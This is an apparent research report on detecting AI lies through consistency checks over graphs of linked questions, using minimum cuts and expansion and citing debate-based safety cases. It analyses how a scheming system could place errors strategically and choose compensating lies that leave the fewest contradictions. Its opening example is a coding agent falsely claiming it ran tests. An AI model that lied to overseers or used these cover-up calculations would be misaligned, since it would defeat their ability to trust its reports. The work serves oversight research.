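# How densely questions must be linked for a single lie to be detected

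## Questions, relations and the idea that one lie forces others

Consistency checking is a way to look for false answers without knowing the true ones. An overseer asks a system many questions, works out how the answers bear on each other, and looks for answers that cannot all be true. Cross-examining lawyers have long done this with witnesses. AI safety researchers can use it too, because they expect to question systems whose answers they often cannot check directly. How well the method works depends on how many relations connect the questions and how those relations are arranged.

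Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding agent, "Did you run the full test suite last night?" The agent did not, but it answers yes. The test program adds a line to a log whenever it runs, and nothing else writes to that log. If the engineer then asks whether the log got a new line last night, the agent must answer yes again or contradict itself. A backup program copies the log every night that the log changes, and on no other night, so the agent must also say yes when asked whether the log was copied. The first lie has now led to two more, and the engineer can detect the third by looking in the backup folder.

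Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, described this pattern in a 2008 essay, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. In his dialogue, someone who claims to have been on a business trip is asked what it was about, and says it involved confidential negotiations with a major client. When the questioner proposes to call the boss to say thanks, the traveller says the boss is away from the office. Not all of these answers are given to keep the story consistent. Claiming confidentiality is a way of refusing to answer, and saying the boss is away keeps the questioner from reaching the one person who knows.

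The dialogue rests on a general claim that facts are connected to one another. A geologist might see at a glance that a pebble did not come from the beach its owner names, by signs the owner has never heard of. Physical influence reaches almost everywhere, but most of it is useless as evidence. A penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ m/s², which is far too little for an astronomer to tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads. Far fewer connections are noticeable, and Yudkowsky described these as something like a network.

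He claimed less than his title suggests. "Not all lies spin out of control", he wrote. He argued that people underestimate the web of connections between facts, but he put no number on how many facts a given lie would touch. Readers of the essay thought he had overestimated the web. One pointed out that if an AI lied about whether its goals had come to include destroying humanity, nobody could catch the lie through its connections until the AI acted. Another suggested lies about one's motives for past actions, since those motives are often vague to begin with. A third objected that electromagnetism holds the pebble together, so the pebble could exist under a quite different law of gravity. These objections are good, and lies that have no checkable connections will need separate treatment. The objections also show that there is no general answer, because whether a lie spreads depends on which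 questions the overseer can ask and what connects them.

### Why overseers of AI want lies to spread

Interest in contagious lies, where one lie forces others, comes from a limit on what training can guarantee. In debate, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue over an answer before a judge, and the designers try to set the rewards so that giving correct answers is the winning strategy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made debate an early focus of its alignment team's research agenda in May 2025. A companion paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), outlines the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a system trained this way. It addresses the risk that a hypothetical agent doing AI research inside an AI company sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

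Even if every step of that argument succeeds, it shows only that the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats those failures as randomly distributed over the questions. According to UK AISI's agenda, the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls which questions it gets wrong. If ε is 0.1% and the system answers 10,000 questions, it can give up to ten wrong answers. If those errors were random, most would concern things that hardly matter, but a strategic system could make all ten on questions about whether its successor is safe to deploy.

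In its safety-case sketch, UK AISI handled this problem by assuming that a maximally competent schemer had placed every error, then arguing that sabotage in the chosen setting would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. This works only where a few false answers do little harm, and the team conceded that the argument fails in high-stakes settings. Geoffrey Irving treated the human judge's mistakes the same way in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). His protocol lets one debater rewrite the judge's answers on up to an ε-fraction of queries, so that only arguments that survive the worst placement of errors can win.

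When a single false answer is enough to do harm, it would help if one lie forced others. Suppose an overseer can check only 100 of the 10,000 answers, picked at random. If just one answer is false, the chance of finding it is 1%. If hiding that lie required 99 more, the chance of finding at least one would be about 64%. If it required 999 more, the overseer would miss them all about once in 40,000 attempts.

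But a lie can force other false answers and still be unlikely to be detected. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example. An overseer asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To test the answer, the overseer asks the same about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, checks that the three answers are consistent, then picks one half and repeats the process until it reaches a single number, which a person checks by hand. Suppose the system is wrong about whether 1 is prime, and its other answers are consistent with that mistake. It then gives the wrong answer for every range that contains 1, including the first. Every comparison passes, so only the hand check can expose the mistake, and it lands on the number 1 with probability 1 in 8,000. The mistake changes the answers for only a dozen or so larger ranges,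 out of nearly 16,000 questions that the splitting could produce.

Blum and colleagues showed in 1993, as *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) recounts, that for some mathematical functions a "self-corrector" can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right, with high probability, on every input. It computes the value at the input of interest from the program's values at randomly chosen related inputs, so placing the errors cleverly doesn't help. Questions such as whether an experiment was sound lack this algebraic structure and are linked only by a patchwork of logical relations. How much of the same protection those relations can give an overseer is an open question.

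Versions of debate differ in how much they use those relations. In the safety-case sketch, UK AISI noted that a debater might defend a false conclusion by defining one term differently in different subclaims. A version called cross-examination punishes such inconsistency, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which does not.

### Definitions

In a *question graph*, the points are questions and the links are logical relations between their answers. Every question here has a yes-or-no answer, and the system must answer each one, so it cannot plead confidentiality as the traveller does. The *degree* of a question, written d, is the number of relations that involve it.

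In a *two-way relation* between two questions, the answer to either one determines the answer to the other. Examples are "the log got a new line if and only if the tests ran" and "exactly one of these two servers holds the file". An implication such as "if the tests passed, then they ran" is a weaker, one-way relation, since a no to the first question leaves the second open. The report covers one-way relations later. A *contradiction* is a relation that the given answers break.

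Mathematicians call a graph of two-way relations a signed graph. Kayal, Sen and Szabó (2026), in *Near-optimal quantum query lower bounds on bipartiteness and expansion testing*, define it using bits. Each link carries a 0 if the two answers agree or a 1 if they differ, and the graph is balanced if some assignment of bits to the points satisfies every link. A question graph whose relations are all true is balanced, because the true answers satisfy them all. The number of links an assignment breaks is its frustration count, which *A modelling and computational study of the frustration index in signed networks* (2016) defines as a sum over the links. In a question graph, this count is the number of contradictions.

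The *lie set* S contains every question that the system answers with something it believes is false. A *lone lie* is a lie set with one question. *Compensating lies* remove contradictions that an earlier lie caused, as the agent's second and third answers do in the opening example. A *verified answer* is one that the overseer can check directly, like the answer about the backup folder, so the overseer catches a lie there immediately.

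A contradiction proves that some answer is false, but not which one. If the agent had said it ran the tests and then denied that the log got a new line, the engineer would have known only that one of the two answers was wrong. To find out which, the engineer would need a verified answer and a chain of relations linking it to the answers in doubt.

A contradiction also does not show whether the speaker lied or made an error. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, and as *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) notes, it is true if that belief is wrong. Errors made without lying may be the more common problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research would leave systematic, undetected errors in it even if none of them intended sabotage. Debate, which aims at correct answers, does not distinguish lies from errors either.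 UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes finding a formal definition of honesty that requires less than correctness.

To count contradictions, we assume that the system's beliefs agree with each other on every relation in the graph, though they need not be true. An honest system then produces no contradictions, so every contradiction comes from the lie set. Without this assumption, an honest but confused system can also contradict itself, and the overseer has to distinguish those contradictions from the ones caused by lies.

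### Where the mathematics comes from

Most of the theorems that bear on question graphs already exist under other names, and the sections below borrow them. Finding the lie set that hides a lie from every verified answer with the fewest contradictions requires a classical result on minimum cuts. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) states that the smallest number of links whose removal separates two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link. Graph theorists have also studied expansion, which measures how many links leave a set of points relative to its size. Further results come from coding theory and the diagnosis of faulty computers. This report derives the translation into lies and contradictions itself, along with the figures for particular layouts and for how many relations an overseer must check, using elementary steps from the definitions above.

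No published paper appears to state the results on cuts and expansion for question graphs, though several come close. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) has language models build graphs whose points are propositions and whose links mark pairs as consistent or inconsistent. These are nearly question graphs, but the paper tests whether the models draw the links correctly. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) uses a program that checks each fact in a store of facts about how things are related to see whether the others contradict it. If one entry makes s the parent of m and another makes m the sister of s, the program flags a conflict. It does not calculate how many further entries a forger would have to change to avoid being flagged.

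Two other papers measure connectedness on different kinds of graphs. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) links the claims in a model's answer to retrieved passages and counts, among other things, the claims with no links. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies the Cheeger inequality, a standard bound on expansion, to the pattern of attention inside a language model. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018) belongs to an older literature on searching with an unreliable informant, but the rules there limit how often the informant may lie, and an overseer of AI cannot impose such a limit. If an equivalent of the question-graph results exists, it is most likely in agreement testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies when many overlapping local answers must come from one global answer.

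### The running example

The example used throughout is a system that answers 10,000 yes/no questions, each with two-way relations to 20 others. Each relation joins two questions, so there are 10,000 × 20 / 2 = 100,000 relations. They are sparse, since 10,000 questions form almost 50 million pairs and only one pair in 500 has a relation. No real set of questions would be this regular, but the regularity means that any difference in the results must come from the layout of the relations.

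In the random layout, each question shares relations with 20 others chosen at random. A question about a budget may share one relation with a question about a server and another with a question about a meeting.

In the ring, the questions are arranged in a circle, and each has relations with the ten nearest on either side. Questions about successive minutes of a machine's activity might have this structure, since the machine's state at one minute constrains its state shortly before and after, but barely constrains its state a week later.

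The third layout has 100 clusters of 100 questions, with 4 links leaving each cluster, like 100 separate projects that rarely refer to one another. The questions in a cluster have 2,000 link-ends between them. Four of these belong to outgoing links, and the other 1,996 pair up to form 998 relations inside the cluster. Across all the clusters, that makes 99,800 internal relations and 200 between clusters, for the same total of 100,000.

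## How many contradictions a lie leaves

When all relations are two-way, the number of contradictions depends only on which questions the system lies about. Suppose a relation links questions A and B. If the system answers both honestly, the relation holds because the system's beliefs are consistent. If it lies about both, both answers flip and the relation still holds, because answers that matched still match and answers that differed still differ. If it lies about only one, only that answer flips, and the relation breaks.

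The argument is shorter if we write each answer as a bit. Let t be the answer the system believes, and let s be 1 if it lies about the question and 0 if it doesn't. It then answers t + s, counting modulo 2 so that 1 + 1 = 0. A two-way relation requires the answers to A and B to add up to a fixed bit b. The system's beliefs satisfy this relation, so t_A + t_B = b, and the answers it gives add up to b + s_A + s_B. That sum equals b only when s_A = s_B.

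The contradictions are therefore exactly the relations with a lie at one end and an honest answer at the other. Graph theorists call the links between a set of points and the rest of the graph the *cut* around that set. If cut(S) stands for the number of links in the cut around the lie set S, then

number of contradictions = cut(S).

This identity follows from the definitions in a few lines, and people working on other problems have used it. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2014) studies how well a program can label the points of a graph, such as the pixels of an image, from unreliable reports of which neighbours match. One step in its proof is that every link on the boundary of a wrongly labelled region conflicts with the true labels. The wrong labels in the paper are an algorithm's mistakes, but the boundary would be the same if a liar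 had chosen the same labels.

### Six questions worked by hand

The coding agent from the opening example did not run the tests last night. Suppose the tests run on a rented machine that nobody uses for anything else, and the provider charges for every night on which the machine is on. The engineer asks six questions:

- T: Did the tests run?
- L: Did the log get a new line?
- M: Was the rented machine off all night?
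- C: Did the provider charge for the night?
- B: Did the backup program copy the log?
- I: Does the invoice list the night?

The true answer to M is yes, and the other five are no. The engineer can check the backup folder and the invoice, so the answers to B and I are verified. Seven two-way relations connect the questions: T–L, T–M, T–C, L–M, M–C, L–B and C–I. The three that involve M have the form "exactly one of these is true", and the other four have the form "if and only if".

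If the agent lies only about T, it breaks T–L, T–M and T–C. It can repair T–L by also lying about the log, but that breaks L–M and L–B, so the total rises from three to four. The table lists every lie set that contains T and neither of the two verified answers.

| Lie set | Lies | Contradictions | Broken relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 3 | T–L, T–M, T–C |
| T, L | 2 | 4 | T–M, T–C, L–M, L–B |
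| T, M | 2 | 4 | T–L, T–C, L–M, M–C |
| T, C | 2 | 4 | T–L, T–M, M–C, C–I |
| T, L, M | 3 | 3 | T–C, M–C, L–B |
| T, M, C | 3 | 3 | T–L, L–M, C–I |
| T, L, C | 3 | 5 | T–M, L–M, M–C, L–B, C–I |
| T, L, M, C | 4 | 2 | L–B, C–I |

The agent can get down to two contradictions, but only by lying about everything the engineer can't verify. Each further lie removes the contradictions between that question and those the agent already lies about, but adds a contradiction for each of the question's other relations. If the question has d relations and k of them lead to questions the agent already lies about, the number of contradictions changes by d − 2k. Another lie therefore reduces the total only if k is more than half of d.

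### The cheapest cover-up

The *minimum-cut cover-up* for a given lie is the lie set with the smallest cut among those that contain the lie and no verified answers. For T, it is the set in the last row of the table.

An engineer can list all the possibilities for six questions, but this is impractical for 10,000. Graph theorists call the problem finding a minimum cut between two points. Here, one point is the lie and the other is all the verified answers merged into one. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published a solution in 1956, after T. E. Harris had brought them a problem about railway traffic.

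Their max-flow min-cut theorem concerns a network of pipes, each with a limited capacity. The largest flow the network can carry from a source to a destination equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would separate the two. If every pipe has a capacity of one unit, the largest flow can travel as single units along routes that share no pipes. The theorem then reduces to the result mentioned earlier, that the smallest number of links whose removal separates two points equals the largest number of routes between them that share no links. Karl Menger proved a version of this result in 1927.

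Both theorems apply unchanged to question graphs, because cut(S) counts contradictions. The smallest number of contradictions a cover-up can leave equals the largest number of chains of relations that can be drawn from the lie to verified answers without any two chains sharing a relation.

The easy half of this is that five chains with no relation in common force at least five contradictions. Each chain starts inside the lie set and ends at an honest answer outside it, so some relation in the chain must leave the lie set, and that relation is a contradiction. The chains share no relations, so these contradictions are all different.

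The liar can always get down to that number. Suppose the overseer has fitted in as many chains as possible, so that even rerouting would not make room for another. Now take all the questions that an attempt at one more chain could still reach from the lie. Every relation leading out of this set already carries a chain, and no chain comes back into it, or the attempt could have gone further by rerouting that chain. The number of relations leading out therefore equals the number of chains, so this set is a cover-up that leaves the fewest possible contradictions.

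In the engineer's graph, the chains T–L–B and T–C–I share no relation. A third separate chain is impossible because every chain must end with L–B or C–I. If the engineer could also verify that the machine was off, T–M would be a third chain, and the lie would leave at least three contradictions. Verifying more answers would not raise that minimum, because T has only three relations and the agent can always choose not to cover the lie with others.

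Computers find minimum cuts quickly, so an overseer can work out in advance which lies would be easy to cover up, and so can a system that knows the relations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists maximum flow among the methods used to test whether a graph of known facts supports a claim. But a claim can lack support without contradicting anything, and the survey treats consistency as a separate question.

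### Lies that leave no contradiction

To avoid all contradictions, a system that lies about one question must also lie about every question that shares a relation with it, then about all of their neighbours, and so on through the whole *connected component*, which is everything reachable from the first question along relations. If that component contains a verified answer, any lie about the first question will produce a contradiction.

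In the running example, the ring is a single component, and the random layout almost certainly is too. One verified answer among the 10,000 therefore makes a perfectly consistent lie impossible. Of the 100,000 relations, the 9,999 in a *spanning tree* (a set of links that connects every point without closing a loop) are enough for this.

Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues (2014), in *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements*, described the same situation for hidden yes-or-no labels. An observer who has only error-free reports of whether each linked pair matches can recover the labels, up to a global flip, if and only if the graph is connected. The observer guesses one point's label and works out the rest along any spanning tree. If the guess is wrong, all the other labels are wrong too.

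If the overseer cannot verify any answer, the system can avoid contradiction by inverting all of them. The lie set is then the whole graph, so the cut is empty. Without the backup folder and the invoice, the engineer could not distinguish a night when the tests ran, the log grew and the provider charged for the machine from a night when none of this happened. Adding more two-way relations between the same six questions would not help. If the graph has c separate components, the system can invert each one independently, which gives 2^c consistent sets of answers. The overseer therefore needs a verified answer in every component.

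Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with real language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they tried to read yes-or-no answers from a model's internal activity without knowing any true answers. They trained a small classifier to give confident probabilities that added up to one for a statement and its negation. The classifier sorted the statements into two groups, but nothing in the training identified which group was true. To measure accuracy, they scored both ways of labelling the groups and took the better score.

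They also pointed out a way to break the tie in principle. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them is false, so the statement "both are true" is also false, and whichever group contains it is the false one. This works because it relates three statements at once. A two-way relation between two questions can't break the tie. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises a broader doubt, citing an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has found the truth. Features of a text other than its truth can also be consistent.

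### Checking a single chain

An overseer with a verified answer can test a suspicious one by checking any chain of two-way relations between them, rather than the whole graph. If the suspicious answer is a lie, the chain starts with a lie and ends with an honest answer, so somewhere along it a lie is directly followed by an honest answer, and those two answers contradict each other. The chain may switch between lies and honest answers several times, but it always contains an odd number of contradictions.

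An overseer who checks every relation on the chain will therefore always find a contradiction, however many compensating lies the system tells. Skipping even one relation removes this guarantee. If the engineer checks T–L but not L–B, the agent can lie about the tests and the log, tell the truth about the backup, and pass.

The layout determines how much work this takes. In the random layout, a question has 20 neighbours, at most 380 questions two steps away and at most 7,220 three steps away, so a chain of four or fewer relations connects almost any two of the 10,000 questions. In the ring, each relation spans at most ten places. If the only verified answer is on the opposite side of the ring, the shortest chain has 500 relations.

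An overseer who trusts every relation on the chain doesn't need the system's answers. "The tests ran if and only if the log got a new line" and "the log got a new line if and only if the backup program copied it" combine into "the tests ran if and only if the backup program copied the log". The engineer can look in the backup folder to find out whether the tests ran, without asking the agent. A denser graph adds nothing when the relations are two-way and reliable, because one chain to a verified answer is enough.

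### What density adds

Density matters when the overseer checks only a sample of the relations, or when some relations are wrong or one-way. A lie can be consistent with every one-way implication in a chain, so the overseer may miss it even after checking the whole chain.

The simplest case is sampling, where an overseer checks each relation between questions with 10% probability. On a spanning tree, a lone lie at the end of a branch leaves one contradiction, which the overseer misses 90% of the time. If the question has 20 relations, the lie leaves 20 contradictions, and the overseer misses all of them about 12% of the time.

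Protecting against every possible set of lies takes far more links. Guruswami, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold*, used a theorem by Karger about random samples of a graph's links. If an overseer checks a fraction η of the links, the theorem ensures that the sample contains about the same fraction of every cut, provided the smallest cut in the graph is well above 12 ln(n)/η, where n is the number of points. With 10,000 questions, this threshold is more than 110 links even if the overseer checks nearly every link. A lone lie in the running example has a cut of 20, so the theorem does not apply. Other arguments may work for particular sets of lies.

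Unreliable relations are the more serious problem. The engineer assumed that only the test program writes to the log, and might be wrong. An automatic checker can also misread a relation. *SoK* reports claims that learned consistency checkers run about ten times faster than exact ones and agree with them 95% of the time, but it warns that such a check is not a certificate. If a checker misjudged 5% of relations independently, a chain of four would contain no misjudgments about 81% of the time. A chain of 500 would contain about 25, and the overseer could not tell them from contradictions caused by a lie.

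Globerson and colleagues proved a version of this for points arranged in a single line. If even a small constant fraction of the links are wrong and nothing else is known about the points, the route between most pairs of distant points contains a bad link. In their example, the first stretch of points has one label and the rest have the other. One link correctly marks the change, but many bad links mark changes that don't exist. No method can tell which link is right, so every method mislabels a constant fraction of the points.

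More relations per question help because the overseer's correct judgments about each question then reliably outnumber its errors. Suppose 10,000 questions form one closed chain, with two relations each, and the overseer misjudges 5% of relations. A lone lie breaks both of its relations, but about 25 honest questions will also appear to break both of theirs. If each question has 20 relations instead, a lone lie shows about 19 contradictions, while an honest question not linked to a lie shows about one. The chance that such an honest question shows ten or more is roughly one in 90 million.

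The number of relations needed depends on the error rate. Abbe and colleagues found that for random graphs of n points, in which a link is wrong with a probability ε close to one half, recovering all the labels takes about 2 ln(n)/(1 − 2ε)² links per point. For 10,000 questions and relations that are wrong 40% of the time, that is about 460 relations per question. The number has to grow with n because a single point can prevent complete recovery. If half or more of a point's links are wrong, its neighbours no longer favour the right label.

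In other layouts, the smallest cut matters as well as the number of links. *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) relates recovery to the size of the smallest cut and how clearly each measurement separates the possible values. In *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information*, Foster, Reichman and Sridharan (2017) showed that direct evidence about each point can make up for some missing links, even if it is only a little better than a coin flip. With this evidence, they could keep the number of wrong labels roughly proportional to the fraction p of wrong links, even on a line or a tree.

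The method splits a denser graph into small pieces, solves each piece from its links, then uses the direct evidence to decide which pieces to flip. With n questions and a fraction p of relations wrong, the number of wrong answers is at most about n × p^⌈Δ/2⌉, where Δ is the smallest number of links that must be cut to split any piece and the brackets round up. For 10,000 questions with 5% of relations wrong, raising Δ from two to four would lower this bound from about 500 wrong answers to about 25, ignoring constants and logarithms.

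These theorems are about recovering hidden labels, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. They also assume that errors are spread randomly across relations. A system that knew which relations the overseer had got wrong could design its lies to exploit those errors.

### Lying about a whole cluster

The clustered layout has much smaller cuts than the other two. Suppose the overseer cannot verify any answer in one cluster. If the system lies about one question there, it leaves 20 contradictions. If it lies about all 100, every relation inside the cluster holds and only the four relations leading out of it break. The system can therefore cover up a lie in this cluster and leave at most four contradictions, because at most four chains can leave the cluster without sharing a relation.

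A general formula shows where the other contradictions went. When every question has d relations, the questions in S have d|S| link-ends between them, where |S| is the number of lies. A relation with both ends in S uses up two of those link-ends and holds. If e(S) is the number of such relations,

cut(S) = d|S| − 2e(S).

This gives 20 − 0 = 20 contradictions for a lone lie and 20 × 100 − 2 × 998 = 4 for the whole cluster. To get from 20 to 4, the system had to tell 99 more lies, and stopping partway would have left more contradictions. Lying about 50 randomly chosen questions in the cluster would leave about 506 on average. A better choice of 50 would leave fewer, and how many fewer depends on the cluster's expansion.

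The four remaining contradictions are easy to overlook, because an overseer who misjudges 5% of relations will also see about 50 false contradictions inside the cluster. Looking for the answers that best fit the relations may not help. Guruswami and colleagues showed that the truth and the truth with every answer inverted fit better than anything else if fewer than half the links in every cut are wrong. For a cluster with four outgoing links, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 1.4%, so among 100 such clusters, one or two would fit at least as well with their answers inverted.

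Lying across the cluster leaves more contradictions if one answer inside it is verified. Suppose all 20 of that question's relations stay within the cluster. The system must answer it honestly, so lying about the other 99 questions would break those 20 relations as well as the four links out of the cluster. That makes 24 contradictions, more than the lone lie leaves.

Even without a verified answer there, a large cover-up carries a risk of its own. If the overseer checks some answers at random, as in the earlier example with 100 checks, every further lie makes it likelier that one of them turns up. A liar has to weigh that against the contradictions. If each lie is as risky to the system as λ contradictions, it will choose the lie set that minimizes

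cut(S) + λ|S|.

This is again a minimum-cut problem. Linking every question to the merged verified answers with strength λ adds a penalty of λ for each lie, and the same algorithms find the best set of lies. In the cluster, the lone lie has a penalty of 20 + λ and the full cover-up has a penalty of 4 + 100λ. The full cover-up has the lower penalty only if λ is below 16/99, so each additional lie must be less than about a sixth as risky as a contradiction.

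## Expansion: when covering up a lie makes matters worse

A system that lies about a whole cluster reduces its contradictions from 20 to four because only four relations lead out of the cluster. In some layouts, though, every large group of questions has many relations leading out of it, so lying about the whole group leaves more contradictions than lying about one question in it. Graph theorists measure this property as *expansion*.

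Hoory, Linial and Wigderson (2006), in *Expander Graphs and Their Applications*, define the *edge expansion* of a graph, written h, as the smallest value of

cut(S) / |S|

over all sets S that contain at least one point and at most half of the points. The limit of one half matters because a set and its complement have the same cut. Without it, a set containing nearly every point would bring the ratio close to zero in any sparse graph. In a question graph, cut(S) counts contradictions, so a system that lies about m questions leaves at least h × m contradictions, as long as m is at most half the total. If h is 5, lying about 100 questions leaves at least 500.

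*Vertex expansion* counts the points outside S that have a link into it, rather than the links. Suppose one question, the hub, has a two-way relation with each of 9,999 others, and those have no other relations. Any set of up to half the questions has at least one outgoing link per question, so the edge expansion is 1. But if the system lies about 5,000 of the outer questions, all 5,000 contradictions are with the hub, so the vertex expansion is at most 1/5,000. An overseer who saw these contradictions would naturally suspect the hub's answer, even though it is the only honest one involved. From here on, "expansion" means edge expansion.

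### Degree, connectedness and minimum cut

A high degree does not guarantee expansion. Every question in the clustered layout has 20 relations, but only four links leave each cluster of 100 questions, so h is at most 0.04.

A connected graph can still have low expansion. If 10,000 questions form one closed chain, an unbroken run of 5,000 has only two links to the rest, so the graph's expansion is 2/5,000, or 0.0004.

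The minimum cut of a graph is the smallest number of links whose removal splits it in two. The ring's minimum cut is 20, the largest possible when every question has 20 links, because removing all of one question's links always splits it off. Expansion also accounts for how many questions are split off, by dividing the number of links removed by the number of questions. A block of 5,000 neighbouring questions on the ring has only 110 outgoing links, so the ring's expansion is at most 110/5,000, or 0.022.

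Strictly, *expanders* are a family of ever larger graphs, all with the same degree, in which h stays above some fixed positive number. The random layout meets this definition, but the ring does not, because doubling the number of questions halves the ratio for its largest blocks.

### Bounds from the second eigenvalue

There are too many sets of up to 5,000 questions to check them all, so mathematicians bound expansion indirectly. They start from the *adjacency matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every question, which has a 1 where two questions share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. A number μ is an eigenvalue of this table if we can give each question a value, not all zero, so that the values of each question's neighbours add up to μ times its own value.

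When every question has d relations, the largest eigenvalue is d, which comes from giving every question the same value. The second-largest, written λ, is close to d if the values can be positive in one part of the graph and negative in another while changing little from neighbour to neighbour. That is possible only if some large part has weak ties to the rest. (The λ in the previous section, for the risk of a further lie, is a different number.)

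The difference d − λ is the *spectral gap*, and Hoory and colleagues give these bounds:

(d − λ)/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2d(d − λ)).

Dodziuk proved them in the 1980s, as did Alon and Milman independently, following a theorem of Cheeger's about curved spaces. The proof of the lower bound also yields a bound for sets of each size:

cut(S) ≥ (d − λ) × |S| × (n − |S|) / n.

To see why, give each question in S the value n − |S| and every other question the value −|S|, so that the values add up to zero. A link in the cut joins values that differ by n, and every other link joins equal values, so the squared differences over all links add up to n² × cut(S). For any values that add up to zero, the sum of squared differences is at least (d − λ) times the sum of the squared values, which here is n|S|(n − |S|). Dividing by n² gives the bound.

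The bounds on h can be loose. For the ring, λ is about 0.00015 below 20, so h is between 0.00008 and 0.08.

### The random layout against the ring

In the random layout, λ is about 8.7. Alon and Boppana proved that no large graph of degree d can have a λ much below 2√(d − 1), which is 8.72 when d is 20. Random graphs come very close to this limit. According to *Lecture Notes on Edge Universality for Random Regular Graphs* (2026), about 83% of large random graphs of a given degree have a λ below 2√(d − 1).

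The rest miss it narrowly. Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024), in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs*, worked out how λ varies from one random graph to another. If their formula for very large graphs holds at 10,000 questions, λ typically varies by about 0.01. The argument below only requires λ to be a little under 10.

With λ at 8.72, h is at least (20 − 8.72)/2 = 5.64. The upper bound is 21, which is useless because no question has more than 20 relations. Choosing half the questions at random gives a better upper bound. About half of all relations then have exactly one end in the chosen set, so about 50,000 relations lead out of it, or ten per question in the set. So h is between 5.64 and roughly 10.

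Now suppose the system lies about some number of questions between 2 and 9,998. The product |S|(n − |S|) is smallest at the two ends of that range, so it is enough to check a lie set of two:

(20 − 8.72) × 2 × 9,998 / 10,000 ≈ 22.6.

Every set of lies in the range therefore leaves more contradictions than the 20 that a single lie leaves. Lying about 9,999 questions also leaves 20. Only lying about all 10,000 leaves fewer, with no contradictions at all, but one verified answer rules that out.

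For 5,000 lies, the bound is

(20 − 8.72) × 5,000 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 28,200.

On the ring, the system can choose a block of 5,000 consecutive questions. The last question in the block has relations with ten questions outside it, the one before it with nine, and so on down to one. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 contradictions at each end, or 110 in total.

| Lies | Random layout: at least | Ring: one block |
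|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 | 38 |
| 10 | 113 | 110 |
| 100 | 1,117 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10,150 | 110 |
| 5,000 | 28,200 | 110 |
| 9,999 | 20 | 20 |

The entry for two lies comes from the counting formula in the previous section, since two questions share at most one relation.

Hoory and colleagues also prove a stronger result for small sets: in almost every random graph of degree d, each set below some small fraction of the points has nearly d − 2 outgoing links per point. No layout can do much better, because a connected set of m questions contains at least m − 1 links, so when d is 20, at most 18m + 2 links lead out of it. In the random layout, a liar who tries to cover up by lying about neighbouring questions too will typically go from 20 contradictions to 38, then 56, then 74.

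In *High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing*, Kaufman and Lubotzky (2013) proved a closely related theorem. Property testing studies how to check whether a large object has a property by examining a few random parts of it. In their example, the object is a graph whose points are labeled 0 or 1, and the property is that all the labels are the same. The tester picks a random link and compares the labels at its two ends.

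They showed that a graph has expansion ε, in their scaling, if and only if the chance of a mismatch is at least ε times the fraction of labels that would have to change to make them all equal. If 1 marks a lie and 0 an honest answer, the mismatches are the contradictions. In an expander, contradictions therefore increase at least in proportion to how far the system is from answering every question honestly or lying on every question, whichever is nearer. Here ε equals 2h/d, which is at least 0.56 for the random layout and at most 0.0022 for the ring.

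### Does expansion force one lie to become many?

These figures can suggest that expansion makes lies contagious. The argument would go like this:

1. In an expander, every set of up to half the questions has many relations leading out of it.
2. A lone lie therefore contradicts many honest answers.
3. If the system keeps to its lie, it can remove each contradiction only by lying about the question at the other end.
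4. The larger lie set has even more relations leading out of it, so the system must lie again.
5. The lies spread until they cover most of the graph, and a verified answer exposes them.

The first three steps are sound, although the second needs only a high degree. The fourth step fails. The larger lie set does have more relations leading out of it, but this is a reason for the system to stop adding lies, because one compensating lie raises the number of contradictions from 20 to 38. A system designed to keep contradictions low will tell the original lie and answer everything else honestly. The word "must" would be justified only if the system could not leave any contradiction unresolved, and expansion does not imply that.

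The assumption is true if an overseer checks every relation and rejects all the answers when a single relation fails. The lie must then spread through its whole connected component, as it would on the ring or a spanning tree. This is the only case where the conclusion holds, and connectedness is enough to prove it. Expansion affects only how many steps the spread takes.

An overseer with an unreliable checker has to tolerate some contradictions. In the random layout with one verified answer, the system cannot lie about anything if the overseer tolerates fewer than 20. If the overseer tolerates 20 or more, the single lie passes without other lies to cover it, so no level of tolerance makes the system turn one lie into fifty.

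In the clustered layout, low expansion causes one lie to force many others at some levels of tolerance. Suppose the overseer tolerates between 4 and 19 contradictions and cannot verify any answer in a certain cluster. The system can lie about a question there, but if the cluster is well connected inside, the system has to lie about essentially all of the other 99 too.

How many it forces depends partly on the degree. The questions in a set of m have at most m(m − 1)/2 relations with one another. If every question has 20 relations, lying about all m therefore leaves at least

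20m − m(m − 1) = m(21 − m)

contradictions, whatever the layout. This is more than 20 for any m from 2 to 19, and exactly 20 when m is 20. A cover-up needs at least 21 lies, counting the original, before it can improve on the lone lie. High expansion can ensure that no such cover-up exists.

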